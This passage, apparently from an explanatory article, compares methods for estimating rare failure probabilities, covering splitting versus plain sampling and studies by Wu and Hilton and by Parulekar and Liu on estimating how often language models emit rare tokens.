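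The advantage of splitting over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. Webb and colleagues moved each copy 1,000 times per level, so every level took about 10 million passes. Estimating a failure rate of 3 in 10 million takes seven levels, or about 70 million passes. The same number of plain draws would include about 20 failures, enough for a rough estimate. At a rate of one in a trillion, splitting takes about 120 million passes, while plain sampling takes about 3 trillion draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

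Splitting works well only if the score rises gradually towards failures and the small steps explore the whole region above each threshold. If the score doesn't rise on the way to a fault, the fault is as hard to find by splitting as by any other search. Webb and colleagues also advise against relying on splitting when there is an attacker, who can use a failure whose probability is practically zero.

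Language models pose a further difficulty because text can't change in small steps. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often random text from a specified source would make a small model output a particular rare token next. Importance sampling searches for texts that produce the token, while extrapolation uses the scores the model computes on ordinary random texts. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than plain sampling.

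Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods again on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had established the true probabilities by running the models on more than 4 billion random texts from each source. This time, importance sampling often found no text that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

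They also adapted splitting to language models by applying it to the numbers inside the model, which can change gradually, rather than to the text. This requires assuming how those numbers are distributed. They fitted a distribution that allows for extreme values but treats the numbers as independent after rescaling. Where it fitted badly, some estimates were much too low. By contrast, the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

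The better method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When they penalized high and low estimates roughly equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and about as well as extrapolation on the third. When they penalized low estimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better. A tester deciding whether a dangerous failure is rare enough to ignore would have good reason to prefer the method that errs on the high side.
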